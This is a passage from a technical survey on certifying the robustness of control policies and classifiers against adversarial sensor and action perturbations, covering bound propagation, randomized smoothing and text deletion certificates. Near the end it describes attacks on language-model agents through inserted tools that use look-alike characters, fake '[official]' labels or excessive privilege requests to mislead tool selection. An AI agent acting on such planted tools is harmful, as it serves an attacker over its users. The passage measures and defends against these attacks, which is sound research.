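| Networks | Two small layers in the tests | Up to large image networks | Any that can run thousands of times per decision |
| Cost per decision | About 1 to 2 milliseconds | Up to the time limit; exponential at worst | 2 to 9 seconds for 10,000 samples |
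| Guarantee | Sound limit on the loss in score | Sound proof of stability, or a counterexample | Statistical radius for stability |
| Policy it covers | The network with CARRL's rule | The original network | The smoothed policy |

LoAct requires extra computation at every step of deployment because the policy it certifies is the one that averages over noise. CARRL also runs during deployment, but it is fast enough for a robot. A stability proof for the original network adds no computation at run time, but it covers only the observations someone has checked.

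The choice of norm can rule out a method before its computation time matters. LoAct, with 10,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, cannot certify a radius above about $2.25\sigma$, even if the best action gets the highest possible score on every noisy copy and the others get the lowest. For Pong with $\sigma = 0.03$, this limit is 0.067, and a hundred times as many samples would raise it only to 0.09. On an 84 × 84 image, a common format for Atari policies, shifting every pixel by 1/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of $84/255 \approx 0.33$. LoAct therefore cannot cover the budget for which Zhang and colleagues certified every action in Pong. Their certificate does not cover a change of 17 brightness levels in a single pixel, which is within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.067.

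## Certifying a continuous action

A continuous action usually changes when the reading changes even slightly, so the property to certify is the bound $U$ on how far the action can move. Zhang and colleagues compute this bound for policies trained with two standard algorithms, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), whose network outputs a single action, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), whose network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the policy draws its action. For PPO, $U$ limits how far that mean can move. Dividing the action range into bins would make it possible to certify that the chosen bin stays the same, but it would also change the policy.

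### Bounds from the network's weights

Bound propagation works on an action just as it does on a score. Suppose the cart tries to return to the centre in one step, as far as its motor allows, so its command is $-o$ cut off at ±0.5. A network with two hidden units computes this exactly:

$$\pi(o) = 0.5 - \text{ReLU}(o+0.5) + \text{ReLU}(o-0.5).$$

At a reading of 0.4 the command is −0.4. If an adversary can shift the reading by 0.3, it lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and the true command lies between −0.5 and −0.1. The smallest valid $U$ is therefore 0.3.

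Plain interval bounds are looser. The first unit's output lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and the second's between 0 and 0.2, so the command lies between −0.7 and 0.1, and $U = 0.5$. This treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same reading. CARRL keeps that dependence by tracing linear bounds back to the reading. The first unit is always active, so the command is $-o + \text{ReLU}(o-0.5)$. The upper line for the undecided second unit is $(o-0.1)/3$, so the command is at most $-\frac{2}{3}o - \frac{1}{30}$, which never exceeds −0.1. The lower line gives a lower bound of −0.63 on the command, so $U$ is 0.3, the exact value.

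Zhang and colleagues combine the two steps, using intervals for the hidden units and linear bounds for the output. This takes a few times as much computation as running the network once. If the policy controls several motors, the calculation gives a lower and an upper limit for each, and $U$ is the norm of the largest deviations.

A cruder method uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so multiplying together the largest stretch factor of each weight matrix gives a valid $K$. In the example, both layers have a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $K = 2$ and $U = 0.6$. This bound is twice the true value, but $K$ holds at every observation, while the bound of 0.3 applies only to a reading of 0.4.

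Zhang and colleagues mainly used their bounds as a training penalty, and they tested the resulting policies by attacking them. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ordinary PPO scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. Training with bound propagation raised these scores to 3,704 and 1,224. Estimating the worst case by noisy gradient steps, which gives no guaranteed bound, produced 3,523 and 1,403. This estimate also did better in Humanoid (6,074 against 4,690 under attack), but with DDPG on an inverted pendulum it scored 423 under attack, while bound propagation still scored the full 1,000. None of these returns is certified. Zhang and colleagues leave certifying them as an open problem, because it also requires a bound on how the environment responds to a changed action.

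### The smoothed mean

The simplest way to smooth a continuous action is to take its average over noisy readings, $g(o) = \mathbb{E}[\pi(o+\Delta)]$, with the same Gaussian noise $\Delta$ as before. If every action lies between $l$ and $u$, we can rescale it to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the Gaussian comparison from the previous section. For any $\delta$ with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\varepsilon$,

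$$g(o+\delta) \le l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(o)-l}{u-l}\right) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

and a minus sign in front of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ gives the lower bound.

For actions between −1 and 1 and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5\sigma$, a mean of 0 can move by at most 0.383. The largest possible move is about 0.395, from −0.197 to 0.197 or back. The bound is tighter near the ends of the range, where a mean of 0.9, for example, cannot fall below 0.748. Wu and colleagues prove a simpler bound, a slope of at most $\frac{u-l}{\sigma}\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which would allow a move of 0.80.

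This bound depends only on the average of the noisy actions and their assumed range, so it does not change with how widely the actions are spread within that range. If the range is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee.

### The smoothed median

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in object detection, where a network outputs the coordinates of boxes around objects. In *Detection as Regression*, they replaced the mean with a percentile, usually the median.

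The proof turns a question about an action into one about a probability. For a threshold $y$, let

$$F_o(y) = \mathbb{P}[\pi(o+\Delta) \le y]$$

be the share of noisy actions at or below $y$. This share is the average of a function that equals 1 if the action is at most $y$ and 0 otherwise, so the Gaussian comparison applies with no assumption about the range of actions:

$$F_{o+\delta}(y) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(F_o(y)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

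Suppose we want to bound the $p$-th percentile, with $p$ written as a fraction. Set $\overline{p} = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \varepsilon/\sigma)$ and let $y$ be the $\overline{p}$-th percentile of the clean noisy actions, meaning those around the unaltered reading. Then $F_o(y)$ is at least $\overline{p}$, and the right-hand side is at least $p$. So at least a share $p$ of the noisy actions around the altered reading lies at or below $y$, and their $p$-th percentile cannot exceed $y$. The same argument for the shares above a threshold gives the lower bound, with $\underline{p} = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma)$. Writing $h_p$ for the $p$-th percentile,

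$$h_{\underline{p}}(o) \le h_p(o+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(o).$$

For the median and $\varepsilon = 0.5\sigma$, the two fractions are $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.309$ and $\Phi(0.5) = 0.691$. For any attack within the budget, the median stays between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the noisy actions without an attack. The distance between those percentiles depends on the network. The table shows three cases for actions between −1 and 1.

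| Clean noisy actions | Median | Largest move of the median | Mean | Largest move of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly normal around 0, standard deviation 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.383 |
| 95% at 1, 5% at −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.152 |
| 60% at −1, 40% at 1 | −1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.395 |

The percentile bound is tighter when most noisy actions are close together. It is exact for a policy that responds linearly to its input. The mean bound is tighter when the noisy actions form two groups of similar size, because a small shift can then move the median from one group to the other.

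An action with a small bound can still be a bad one, however. Suppose the last row describes a vehicle approaching an obstacle, where −1 is hard left and 1 is hard right. The median can flip between two manoeuvres that both avoid the obstacle. The mean is much more stable, but using it would send the vehicle almost straight towards the obstacle.

### Samples and measured bounds

Both versions rely on samples. Chiang and colleagues use the binomial distribution to choose which of the sorted samples bound each percentile. With their 2,000 noisy copies and 99.999% confidence, they must replace the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles with roughly the 26th and 74th percentiles of the samples. Their experiment used a much larger budget, 0.36 with $\sigma = 0.25$, which requires the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles even before allowing for sampling error. Average precision, a standard detection score, fell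 from 48.7% to about 32% after smoothing, and the certified value was only 4.2%. An attack within the budget lowered recall by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the bound is loose, but their attack used only five noisy copies to estimate each gradient and may have been weak.

Sun and colleagues brought the median to reinforcement learning with S-PPO, which trains a PPO policy under noise and takes the median action over 100 noisy copies of the reading. To correct for sampling error at $\alpha = 0.05$, they shift the median by 12.2 percentage points before applying the formula, which moves the bounds for $\varepsilon = 0.5\sigma$ out to the 21st and 79th percentiles. This correction covers error in the median computed at the altered reading. But the percentiles at the clean reading are also estimated from 100 copies, and correcting for that error too would move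 the bounds to about the 9th and 91st percentiles.

They measured the bounds as half the distance between the lower and upper limits, divided by $\varepsilon$. In Hopper this ratio averaged 4.19 for ordinary PPO with smoothing added only at test time, 1.62 for S-PPO, and 0.66 for S-PPO with the training penalty of Zhang and colleagues. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the last ratio means the action moves by about 0.07 at most in a typical state. Training with noise did not always tighten the bounds. With one robust training method, it raised the ratio in the Walker task from 7.96 to 8.67. These ratios are averages over visited states, and a guarantee for an episode would need the largest value.

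Smaller action bounds also did not always mean higher returns under attack. S-PPO trained against a learned adversary had ratios of 4.22 in Walker and 8.96 in Hopper, compared with 2.93 and 1.62 for plain S-PPO. Yet its normalized return under the worst attack was 0.449, about twice plain S-PPO's 0.226.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of readings grows, because the same $\ell_\infty$ budget then allows a larger $\ell_2$ norm. Sun and colleagues attacked with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.075 and smoothed with $\sigma = 0.2$. For Walker's 17 readings, this budget allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.31, or about $1.5\sigma$, so the median is only guaranteed to stay between the 6th and 94th percentiles. For Humanoid's 376 readings, the norm could reach $7.3\sigma$, and no practical number of samples would be enough to estimate the required percentiles. Bound propagation handles an $\ell_\infty$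 budget directly, without this conversion.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65%. The paper therefore deploys the unsmoothed policy, which the certificate does not cover, and uses the certificate to check how smooth the network has become through training.

### Several motors and random actions

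Sun and colleagues apply the percentile bound to each coordinate of the action separately, which gives a box that contains every action the adversary can cause. If each of $d$ coordinates can move by up to $U$, the whole action can move by up to $U\sqrt{d}$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. Each coordinate has two limits, so joint confidence requires adding the error probabilities of all $2d$ limits.

The median of each coordinate lies among the values the network produced for that coordinate, but the network may never have chosen that combination of values. Suppose a robot has three motors and, for each motor, the network responds to a third of the noisy copies by running that motor at full power and leaving the other two off. The median for every motor is then zero, so the robot stands still.

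*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding noisy copies that lead to forbidden actions, then taking the vote or median over the rest, can invalidate the certificate. The share of copies that survive changes as the adversary moves the centre of the noise, and the Gaussian comparison does not cover a ratio with a changing denominator. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at a distance of 0.1. Discarding is safe if the surviving copies fill a convex region of the space in which the noise was added. This is hard to guarantee when the noise is added to readings, because the readings that lead to a convex set of permitted actions can form a region of any shape. Using a fixed rule to move each forbidden action to the nearest permitted one avoids this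 problem.

For a policy that outputs a distribution, a bound on the mean action becomes a bound on probabilities. If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation $\sigma_a$ in every coordinate and their means are $d$ apart, their total variation distance is

$$D_{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma_a}\right) - 1.$$

Suppose the cart's motor command is random with $\sigma_a = 0.2$, and no false reading moves its mean by more than $d = 0.15$. The total variation distance is then at most 0.29, so an adversary cannot change the probability of any event, such as a command above 0.4, by more than 29 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues approximate the distance by $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,d/\sigma_a$, which gives 0.60 here. Their derivation omits the factor of one half in the usual definition, so the approximation is still a valid upper bound but about twice as large as necessary.

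Even 0.29 is far too large for their general theorem on lost return, which becomes informative only below about 0.005. The formula also assumes a fixed standard deviation. If the network computes the standard deviation from the reading, that output needs its own bound. S-PPO smooths both the mean and the standard deviation during training but uses only the median of the means when deployed, so its final policy is deterministic and the theorem gives no useful bound for it.

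### How a bounded change grows over time

Let the environment be deterministic, with $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, a_t)$, and let the policy see the true state when there is no attack. Three constants are enough to follow the error:

- $\eta$ is a bound on how far the adversary can move the action at any one step.
- $B$, the action gain, limits how much a change of action changes the next state: $\|F(x,a) - F(x,a')\| \le B\|a-a'\|$.
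- $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, the map from $x$ to $F(x, \pi(x))$.

Compare an attacked run $x'_t$ with a clean run $x_t$ from the same start, and let $e_t$ be the distance between them. At each step the old distance grows by a factor of at most $L$, and the altered action adds at most $B\eta$. So $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + B\eta$, and after $T$ steps

$$e_T \le B\eta\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = B\eta\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}.$$

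With $B = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$, $L = 1.1$ and $T = 20$, the bound is about 5.7. With $L = 1$ the bound is $B\eta T = 2$, and with $L = 0.5$ the error never exceeds 0.2. Of the two policies in the first section that shared a step-wise certificate of 0.15, the one that steers towards the centre has $L = 0.5$ and the one that cancels a reported wind has $L = 1$.

A cart with $L = 1.1$ could have the policy $a = 0.1\,o$, which pushes it away from the centre. If it starts at the centre and nothing disturbs it, it stays there. If an adversary can alter its command by up to 0.1 at each step, the formula guarantees that the cart is still on the track after 11 steps, at most 1.85 metres from the centre. At step 12 the bound is 2.14 metres, which is beyond the end of the track, and an adversary who always pushes the same way does drive the cart off. In systems with more dimensions, the bound is often larger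 than necessary because it assumes that every error points in the direction in which errors grow fastest.

The bound $\eta$ must hold at every state the attacked run visits. A certificate computed along the clean run does not cover those states, but there are several ways to establish the bound there.

A Lipschitz constant for the network gives a bound that holds at every state. The smoothed mean also has such a bound, whatever the network: it cannot move by more than $(u-l)(2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma) - 1)$, which is 0.395 in the earlier example. If the policy estimates the mean from samples, the sampling error adds to this bound. The percentile bound varies from state to state because it depends on how the noisy actions are spread around each reading.

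Another way is to prove the bound $\eta$ for all states within a distance $r$ of the clean run. If the formula gives an error of at most $r$ at step $T$, the attacked run stays within $r$ of the clean run up to that step, because each step uses $\eta$ only at a state already shown to be within $r$. Reachable sets refine this by tracking the set of possible states instead of a single distance.

The bound still holds under random wind if $L$ and $B$ hold for every gust. One compares the attacked run with a clean run that meets the same gusts, so the bound holds for each sequence of gusts separately. Turning it into a bound on return is harder. If the reward changes gradually with state and action, one can add up the possible losses. But the cart's reward drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of the track, so a small error that has no effect on the reward in the middle can eliminate it at the edge.

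### Disturbing the action itself

A sudden push or a heavier load can change the effect of a motor command even if every sensor reading is correct. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study two models of such disturbances. In the first, an adversary's action $\bar{a}$ replaces the policy's action $a$ with probability $\rho$ at each step. In the second, the environment always receives the mixture $(1-\rho)a + \rho\bar{a}$. They compare the first to an abrupt push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight.

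For the cart with $\rho = 0.1$, replacement causes rare but possibly large errors. The adversary gets no turn in about 12% of 20-step episodes, but when it gets one, it can command full power in the wrong direction, so a bound $\eta$ on the change of action would have to cover the motor's whole range. The mixture is closer to a bounded change of action, except that the possible shift depends on the command. The adversary can shift a command of 0 by up to 0.05 either way, but it can shift a command of 0.5 only towards the centre, by up to 0.1.

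Tessler and colleagues prove their main results for a finite set of states, a compact and convex set of continuous actions, and a known model in which rewards and transitions vary continuously with the action. Under replacement, some deterministic policy is optimal, and the optimal worst-case value is the same whether the policy or the adversary commits first. Their algorithm converges to this value, and each full round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. The value is a certificate because the optimal policy's expected discounted return is at least this high against every adversary in the model. A fixed policy can also be certified, since the adversary then faces an ordinary decision process whose solution gives the policy's exact worst-case expected return.

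Under the mixture, a random policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one. Suppose there is one state, actions run from −1 to 1, $\rho = 0.5$, and the reward is the size $|a|$ of the resulting action. If the policy always plays $b$, the adversary plays $-b$ and the reward is 0. If the policy plays 1 or −1 on a coin flip, the adversary must choose without seeing the flip, and the expected reward is 0.5 whatever it does. The mixture also makes each round of the algorithm harder, because updating the adversary requires solving a small game instead of an ordinary minimization.

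These guarantees do not hold with neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues call the deep versions heuristics. They trained a DDPG policy and an adversary together on simulated robots, then tested the policy with changed masses and with some of its actions replaced by random ones. In most tasks both versions outscored ordinary DDPG, even without disturbances. The replacement version did worse on the inverted pendulum, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task. Giving the adversary more training steps than the policy also lowered performance, although in theory the order should not matter under replacement. The tests used random disturbances instead of the worst ones, so they would not give a lower bound on return even if the networks had been trained perfectly.

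Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) report only experimental results in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They disturbed the actions, observations or dynamics of a cart-pole and found that policies generally coped best with disturbed actions. An ordinary PPO policy kept almost its full return under a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons on the cart. Brief pulses were an exception, since even a very large one in the observations did little harm, while one in the actions could topple the pole. Two methods designed for robustness did no better overall than ordinary training.

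The comparison between actions and observations is also hard to interpret, because action disturbances are in newtons and observation disturbances are in metres, radians and their rates of change. An action-change bound would put them on the same scale, since $U$ converts a given sensor error into the largest change in force it can cause.

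## Certifying decisions on discrete observations

Of the gridded cart's nine floor switches, only the one under the cart is on. An adversary must change two switches to make the cart appear elsewhere, whether one cell further right or at the far end of the track. Both changes have a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{2}$, so this length does not distinguish small position errors from large ones. Each switch is either off or on, so a certificate for a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers no possible change.

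Other discrete observations have the same problem. If a sensor reports the floor as wood, ice or carpet and the software stores these as 1, 2 and 3, the distance between wood and carpet depends only on the numbering. An edge in a graph is either present or absent. Replacing "left" with "right" in an instruction changes one word and reverses the meaning. The budget for such observations is therefore a count, which can be the number of changed entries ($\ell_0$), separate numbers of added and deleted entries, or, for sequences, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements.

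### Checking every case

If an observation has $d$ entries with $K$ possible values each, an adversary who changes exactly $r$ of them can produce $\binom{d}{r}(K-1)^r$ different observations. When this number is small, the simplest way to certify the decision is to run the policy on all of them. This check is sound and complete, and it applies to the original policy with no added noise.

The cart's sensors are vulnerable to a single fault, because turning off the one active switch produces the same blank reading in every cell. A deterministic policy always takes the same action on a blank reading, but the cart should move right from cell −4 and left from cell 4. So no deterministic policy that steers correctly from both cells can keep both actions unchanged under every single-switch fault. With three identical rows of switches, any two positions differ in six switches, so a policy could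 withstand any two faults. Checking whether a policy does so takes 379 observations for each of the nine positions, or 3,411 in total.

The number of observations to check grows quickly with the number of changes allowed. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) exhaustively checked a classifier of handwritten digits, using black-and-white images of 784 pixels. Changing one pixel gives 784 cases per image and changing two gives 306,936, but changing three would give 80 million. For a 20-word instruction and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, replacing two words already gives 19 billion cases. With a black-box network, every case must be checked, because any unchecked observation could change the decision.

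### Random flips

Lee and colleagues avoid the exhaustive check by using randomized smoothing with noise suited to discrete entries. Each entry keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise switches to one of the other values at random. The smoothed policy takes the action that the original policy chooses most often over many noisy copies of the observation. Their experiments used classifiers, but the proof also applies to policies with discrete actions.

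Take bits with flip probability $p$, and suppose the adversary changes $r$ of them. Any noisy copy $z$ could have come from the clean observation or from the altered one, and the proof compares the two probabilities. Every bit that the adversary left alone contributes the same factor to both, so these bits cancel. If $z$ differs from the clean observation at $q$ of the $r$ changed bits, then

$$\frac{P(z \mid \text{clean})}{P(z \mid \text{altered})} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{r-2q}.$$

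This sorts all noisy copies into $r+1$ groups, one for each value of $q$. Because the ratio is constant within a group, only the total share of votes in each group matters. The proof then assumes the worst network that fits the clean vote. That network's votes fall first in the group with the highest ratio, then in the group with the next highest, and so on. This follows from the same Neyman–Pearson argument as for Gaussian noise.

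Suppose $p = 0.2$ and the network chooses "left" on 90% of the noisy copies of the clean observation.

| Changed bits | $q$ | Group's probability, clean | Group's probability, altered | Votes for "left", clean | Votes for "left", altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
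| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

After one changed bit, "left" keeps at least 0.6 of the votes, which is a majority, so the certificate holds. After two changed bits, the guaranteed share is only 0.3, so the method cannot certify the decision. The actual network might still choose "left", but some other network with the same clean vote would not.

To certify one changed bit at this noise level, the clean vote must exceed 0.875. The threshold rises to 0.969 for two bits and 0.992 for three. These thresholds depend only on $p$ and $r$, so they are the same for every observation and network. The vote is estimated from samples. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for "left", the true share is at least about 0.883 with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify one bit. If 90 of 100 do, the lower limit is about 0.84, which is too low to certify one bit.

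Requiring a majority is stricter than necessary when there are more than two actions. Suppose "left" has 86% of the votes and the other two actions have 7% each. One changed bit could cut the share for "left" to 44%, but it could not raise either of the others above 28%, so "left" would still win. Comparing shares this way requires confidence limits for several actions at once.

The grouping also works for continuous actions when the policy takes the median action, as in the previous section. The share of noisy actions at or below a threshold can be treated as a share of votes, so the same limits apply. With $p = 0.2$, changing one bit can move the median action no further than the 12.5th or 87.5th percentile of the actions the policy chooses on noisy copies of the unchanged observation.

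### Why the number of groups stays small

With more than two categories, a changed entry in a noisy copy can hold the clean value, the altered value or some other value. A value other than these two is equally likely from both observations, so it leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio therefore depends only on the number of changed entries that match the clean observation minus the number that match the altered one. This difference runs from $-r$ to $r$, which gives $2r+1$ groups regardless of the number of categories or entries.

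Lee and colleagues instead grouped the copies by how many of all $d$ entries differed from each of the two observations, which can produce up to $(d+1)^2$ groups. For colour photographs, calculating the threshold took about four days for each radius and noise level. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) introduced the smaller grouping and cut this time to 2.5 milliseconds. The certificates were the same, with both methods certifying a correct answer for 54% of photographs with one changed colour value and 34% with three.

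The certificate is tight in the sense that some network attains the bound, but it can be loose for a particular network. On the digits, Lee and colleagues certified correct answers for 92.1% of images with one changed pixel and 77.4% with two, while their exhaustive check gave 95.4% and 92.6%. Knowing more about the function can make the certificate tighter. For smoothed decision trees that use each input at most once, they computed the exact worst case. The probability it guaranteed differed from the general bound by 0.36 on average for one change and 0.40 for two.

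Gaussian noise can also certify decisions on binary observations, because changing $r$ bits moves the observation a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{r}$. For the same digit classifier, Lee and colleagues found a smaller average certified radius with the Gaussian proof (1.8 pixels) than with the discrete one (3.5 pixels). Rounding each noisy value back to 0 or 1 turns Gaussian noise into random flips, but it does not strengthen the guarantee from the Gaussian proof.

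### Mostly empty observations

Many discrete observations consist mainly of zeros, so random flips can add more false signals than there are real ones. Flipping each switch in the cart's single row with probability 0.2 turns on an average of 1.6 false switches, compared with one real signal. The problem is far worse in graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a flip probability of just 1% would add about 79,000 random edges to Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 research papers. That is about 28 per paper, compared with an average of six real ones.

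They therefore use two probabilities, $p_+$ for turning a 0 into a 1 and $p_-$ for turning a 1 into a 0. The budget also has two parts, with up to $r_a$ entries added by the adversary and up to $r_d$ deleted. If the noise flips $q$ of the changed entries, the ratio becomes

$$\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a-q}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d-q},$$

so there are $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, again regardless of the size of the observation.

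With $p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.6$ and a clean vote of 0.9, the lower bound on the vote is 0.55 after one added entry and 0.33 after two. The bound is also 0.55 after three deleted entries, but it falls to 0.26 after four. The same vote therefore certifies three deletions but only one addition. Certifying a total of $r$ changes of either kind requires checking every way of dividing them between additions and deletions.

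In deployment, the certificate is centred on the observation the policy receives, which an adversary may already have altered. If the adversary added entries, deleting them recovers the true observation. The deletion radius, rather than the addition radius, therefore protects against added entries, as Bojchevski and colleagues point out for graphs.

With equal flip probabilities of 0.1, the average number of changes to the papers' word lists that a classifier could withstand was 2.03 for both additions and deletions. With $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.8$, the averages rose to 4.94 additions and 12.65 deletions. Added edges were the hardest changes to certify, since a few false edges can outweigh a paper's real ones.

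### Hiding entries

Masking hides most of the observation instead of altering it. The network sees $k$ randomly chosen entries out of $d$, and the smoothed policy again takes a vote. If the adversary changed $r$ entries, all of them are hidden with probability

$$\frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

When the mask hides every changed entry, the network receives the same input as it would without an attack, so the vote can fall by at most one minus the probability of this happening. This bound doesn't depend on the kind or size of the change to each entry, which is why *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) describes masking as suitable for both discrete and continuous data.

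With five of the 27 switches visible, a clean vote of 0.9 stays at or above 0.71 after one change and 0.56 after two. But all three of the cart's active switches are hidden in 53% of the copies, so the cart's policy could hardly reach a vote of 0.9 for moving left. Masking works better when the information is spread over many entries, as in images and long texts.

Scholten and colleagues combine masking with noise by randomly selecting some entities, such as the nodes of a graph, and adding noise only to those. This suits an adversary that controls a limited number of entities and can change them only by a limited amount. Masking alone does not account for the limit on the size of the change, and ordinary noise disturbs every entity even though the attack affects only a few.

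### Deleting words

Edit distance counts a word inserted at the start of a text as one change. A position-by-position comparison counts almost the whole text as changed, because every later word moves by one place, so neither flips nor masking gives a useful guarantee against such an insertion.

A certificate for edit distance can use noise that only deletes words. Let the noise delete each word with probability $p$, and let $\mu$ be the clean vote for the chosen action. If the adversary inserts $r$ words, the noise deletes all of them with probability $p^r$. The remaining text then has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the clean text, so the vote is at least $p^r\mu$. If the adversary replaces $r$ words, the two noisy texts have the same distribution when the noise deletes the originals from one and the replacements from the other, so the vote is at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$. With $p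 = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.9$, this bound is above one half for four replacements (0.556) but not for five (0.490). Replacement is the worst kind of edit here, so the certificate covers any four edits.

A fixed deletion rate treats short and long texts very differently. Deleting 90% of a 20-word message leaves about two words, but a 500-word message still has about 50. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate depend on the length $n$:

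$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Long texts then keep about $k$ words on average, however long they are. With $p_{\min} = 0.9$ and $k = 23$, the noise deletes 95% of a 460-word message.

This complicates the proof, because an insertion or deletion changes the length and so the deletion rate. The two probabilities of a given remaining text then also depend on how many words it contains. Huang and colleagues group the possible remainders by length and assume the worst-case allocation, as in the proof for flips. The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they share in order, so the algorithm can check every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements without listing the resulting texts. A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into length ranges and tunes the number of words to keep in each.

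They tested both on four text-classification tasks, using 4,000 noisy copies per text and 95% confidence. The table gives the average number of certified edits, counting wrong answers as zero, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task | No smoothing | Fixed rate, 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings, five classes | (69.3%) | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB film reviews | (93.5%) | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
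| SpamAssassin emails | (98.0%) | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN, unreliable news | (99.2%) | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

The large gains came from AdaptDel+ on spam and news, where a few words left after deletion are often enough to determine the label. Distinguishing five rating levels requires more of the text, and on that task smoothing lowered accuracy by more than ten points while certifying less than one edit on average. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This increase looks larger than the increase in radius because each additional edit can introduce any word in the vocabulary.

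### Choosing a tool

A language-model agent often acts by choosing a tool, such as a calendar or a payment service, after reading the names and descriptions of those available. The actions form a discrete list, but the number of edits to a description is a poor measure of the danger. Changing one word can turn "reads files" into "deletes files", and a complete rewrite can preserve the meaning. In an open registry, attackers can also publish a new tool without editing any existing description.

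Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) conclude in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* that tool descriptions have no natural perturbation radius. Their framework, LLMCert-T, replaces the radius with a probability distribution over the tools an attacker might add. In the main experiment, a search program picks ten candidates from a pool of 300 ordinary tools and five inserted ones, and the agent, a language model, chooses among them. Another language model writes the inserted tools, using the agent's last choice to write five new ones for the next round. Fixed rules then copy the parameter formats of real tools, swap in look-alike characters and add labels such as "[official]". A trial succeeds only if the agent makes a satisfactory choice in all ten rounds.

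From 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues compute an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the probability of ten good choices in a row. The limit was 0.20 both when the inserted tools looked authoritative but did not do the job and when near-duplicates crowded out the real tool. It was 0.65 for tools that requested excessive privileges, 0.73 for descriptions that provoked a refusal, and 0.75 for tools that served a related but different purpose. These limits are not directly comparable with the four tested models' accuracy without inserted tools, which was 71% to 77% for a single choice. The fairer comparison is after one round, when authoritative-looking tools lowered the limit from 0.81 to 0.50.

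An upper limit on success can prove that an agent is fragile, but not that it is safe. An agent with a limit of 0.75 may succeed in fewer than 75% of trials. The limit also concerns average success under one distribution of tools, and it can change with the distribution. For the same agent, the limit for authoritative-looking tools was 0.20 when the generator could see the agent's last choice and 0.37 when it could not. Average success is never lower than success against the worst tools in the distribution, so an upper limit on the average also limits the worst case. A lower limit on the average does not guarantee the same success in the worst case, because an agent that succeeded in 99% of such trials could still fail every time against a publisher whose tools the generator rarely or never produces.

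Yeon and colleagues also used the limits to compare defences. Ensuring that the ten candidates always included a satisfactory tool raised the limit for authoritative-looking tools from 0.20 to 0.43, so the agent often chose wrongly even when a satisfactory tool was available. Removing near-duplicates raised the limit for crowding from 0.20 to 0.45. None of the four other defences they tested raised the limit above 0.50 in either case.

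### Acting on a tool's answer

Worst-case guarantees are possible when the observation has a fixed format and someone can list its plausible errors. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies whether an agent may act on a record returned by a tool. The record has categories, such as its source, and numbers, such as a risk score. The error budget allows one wrong category and a limited drift in the numbers.

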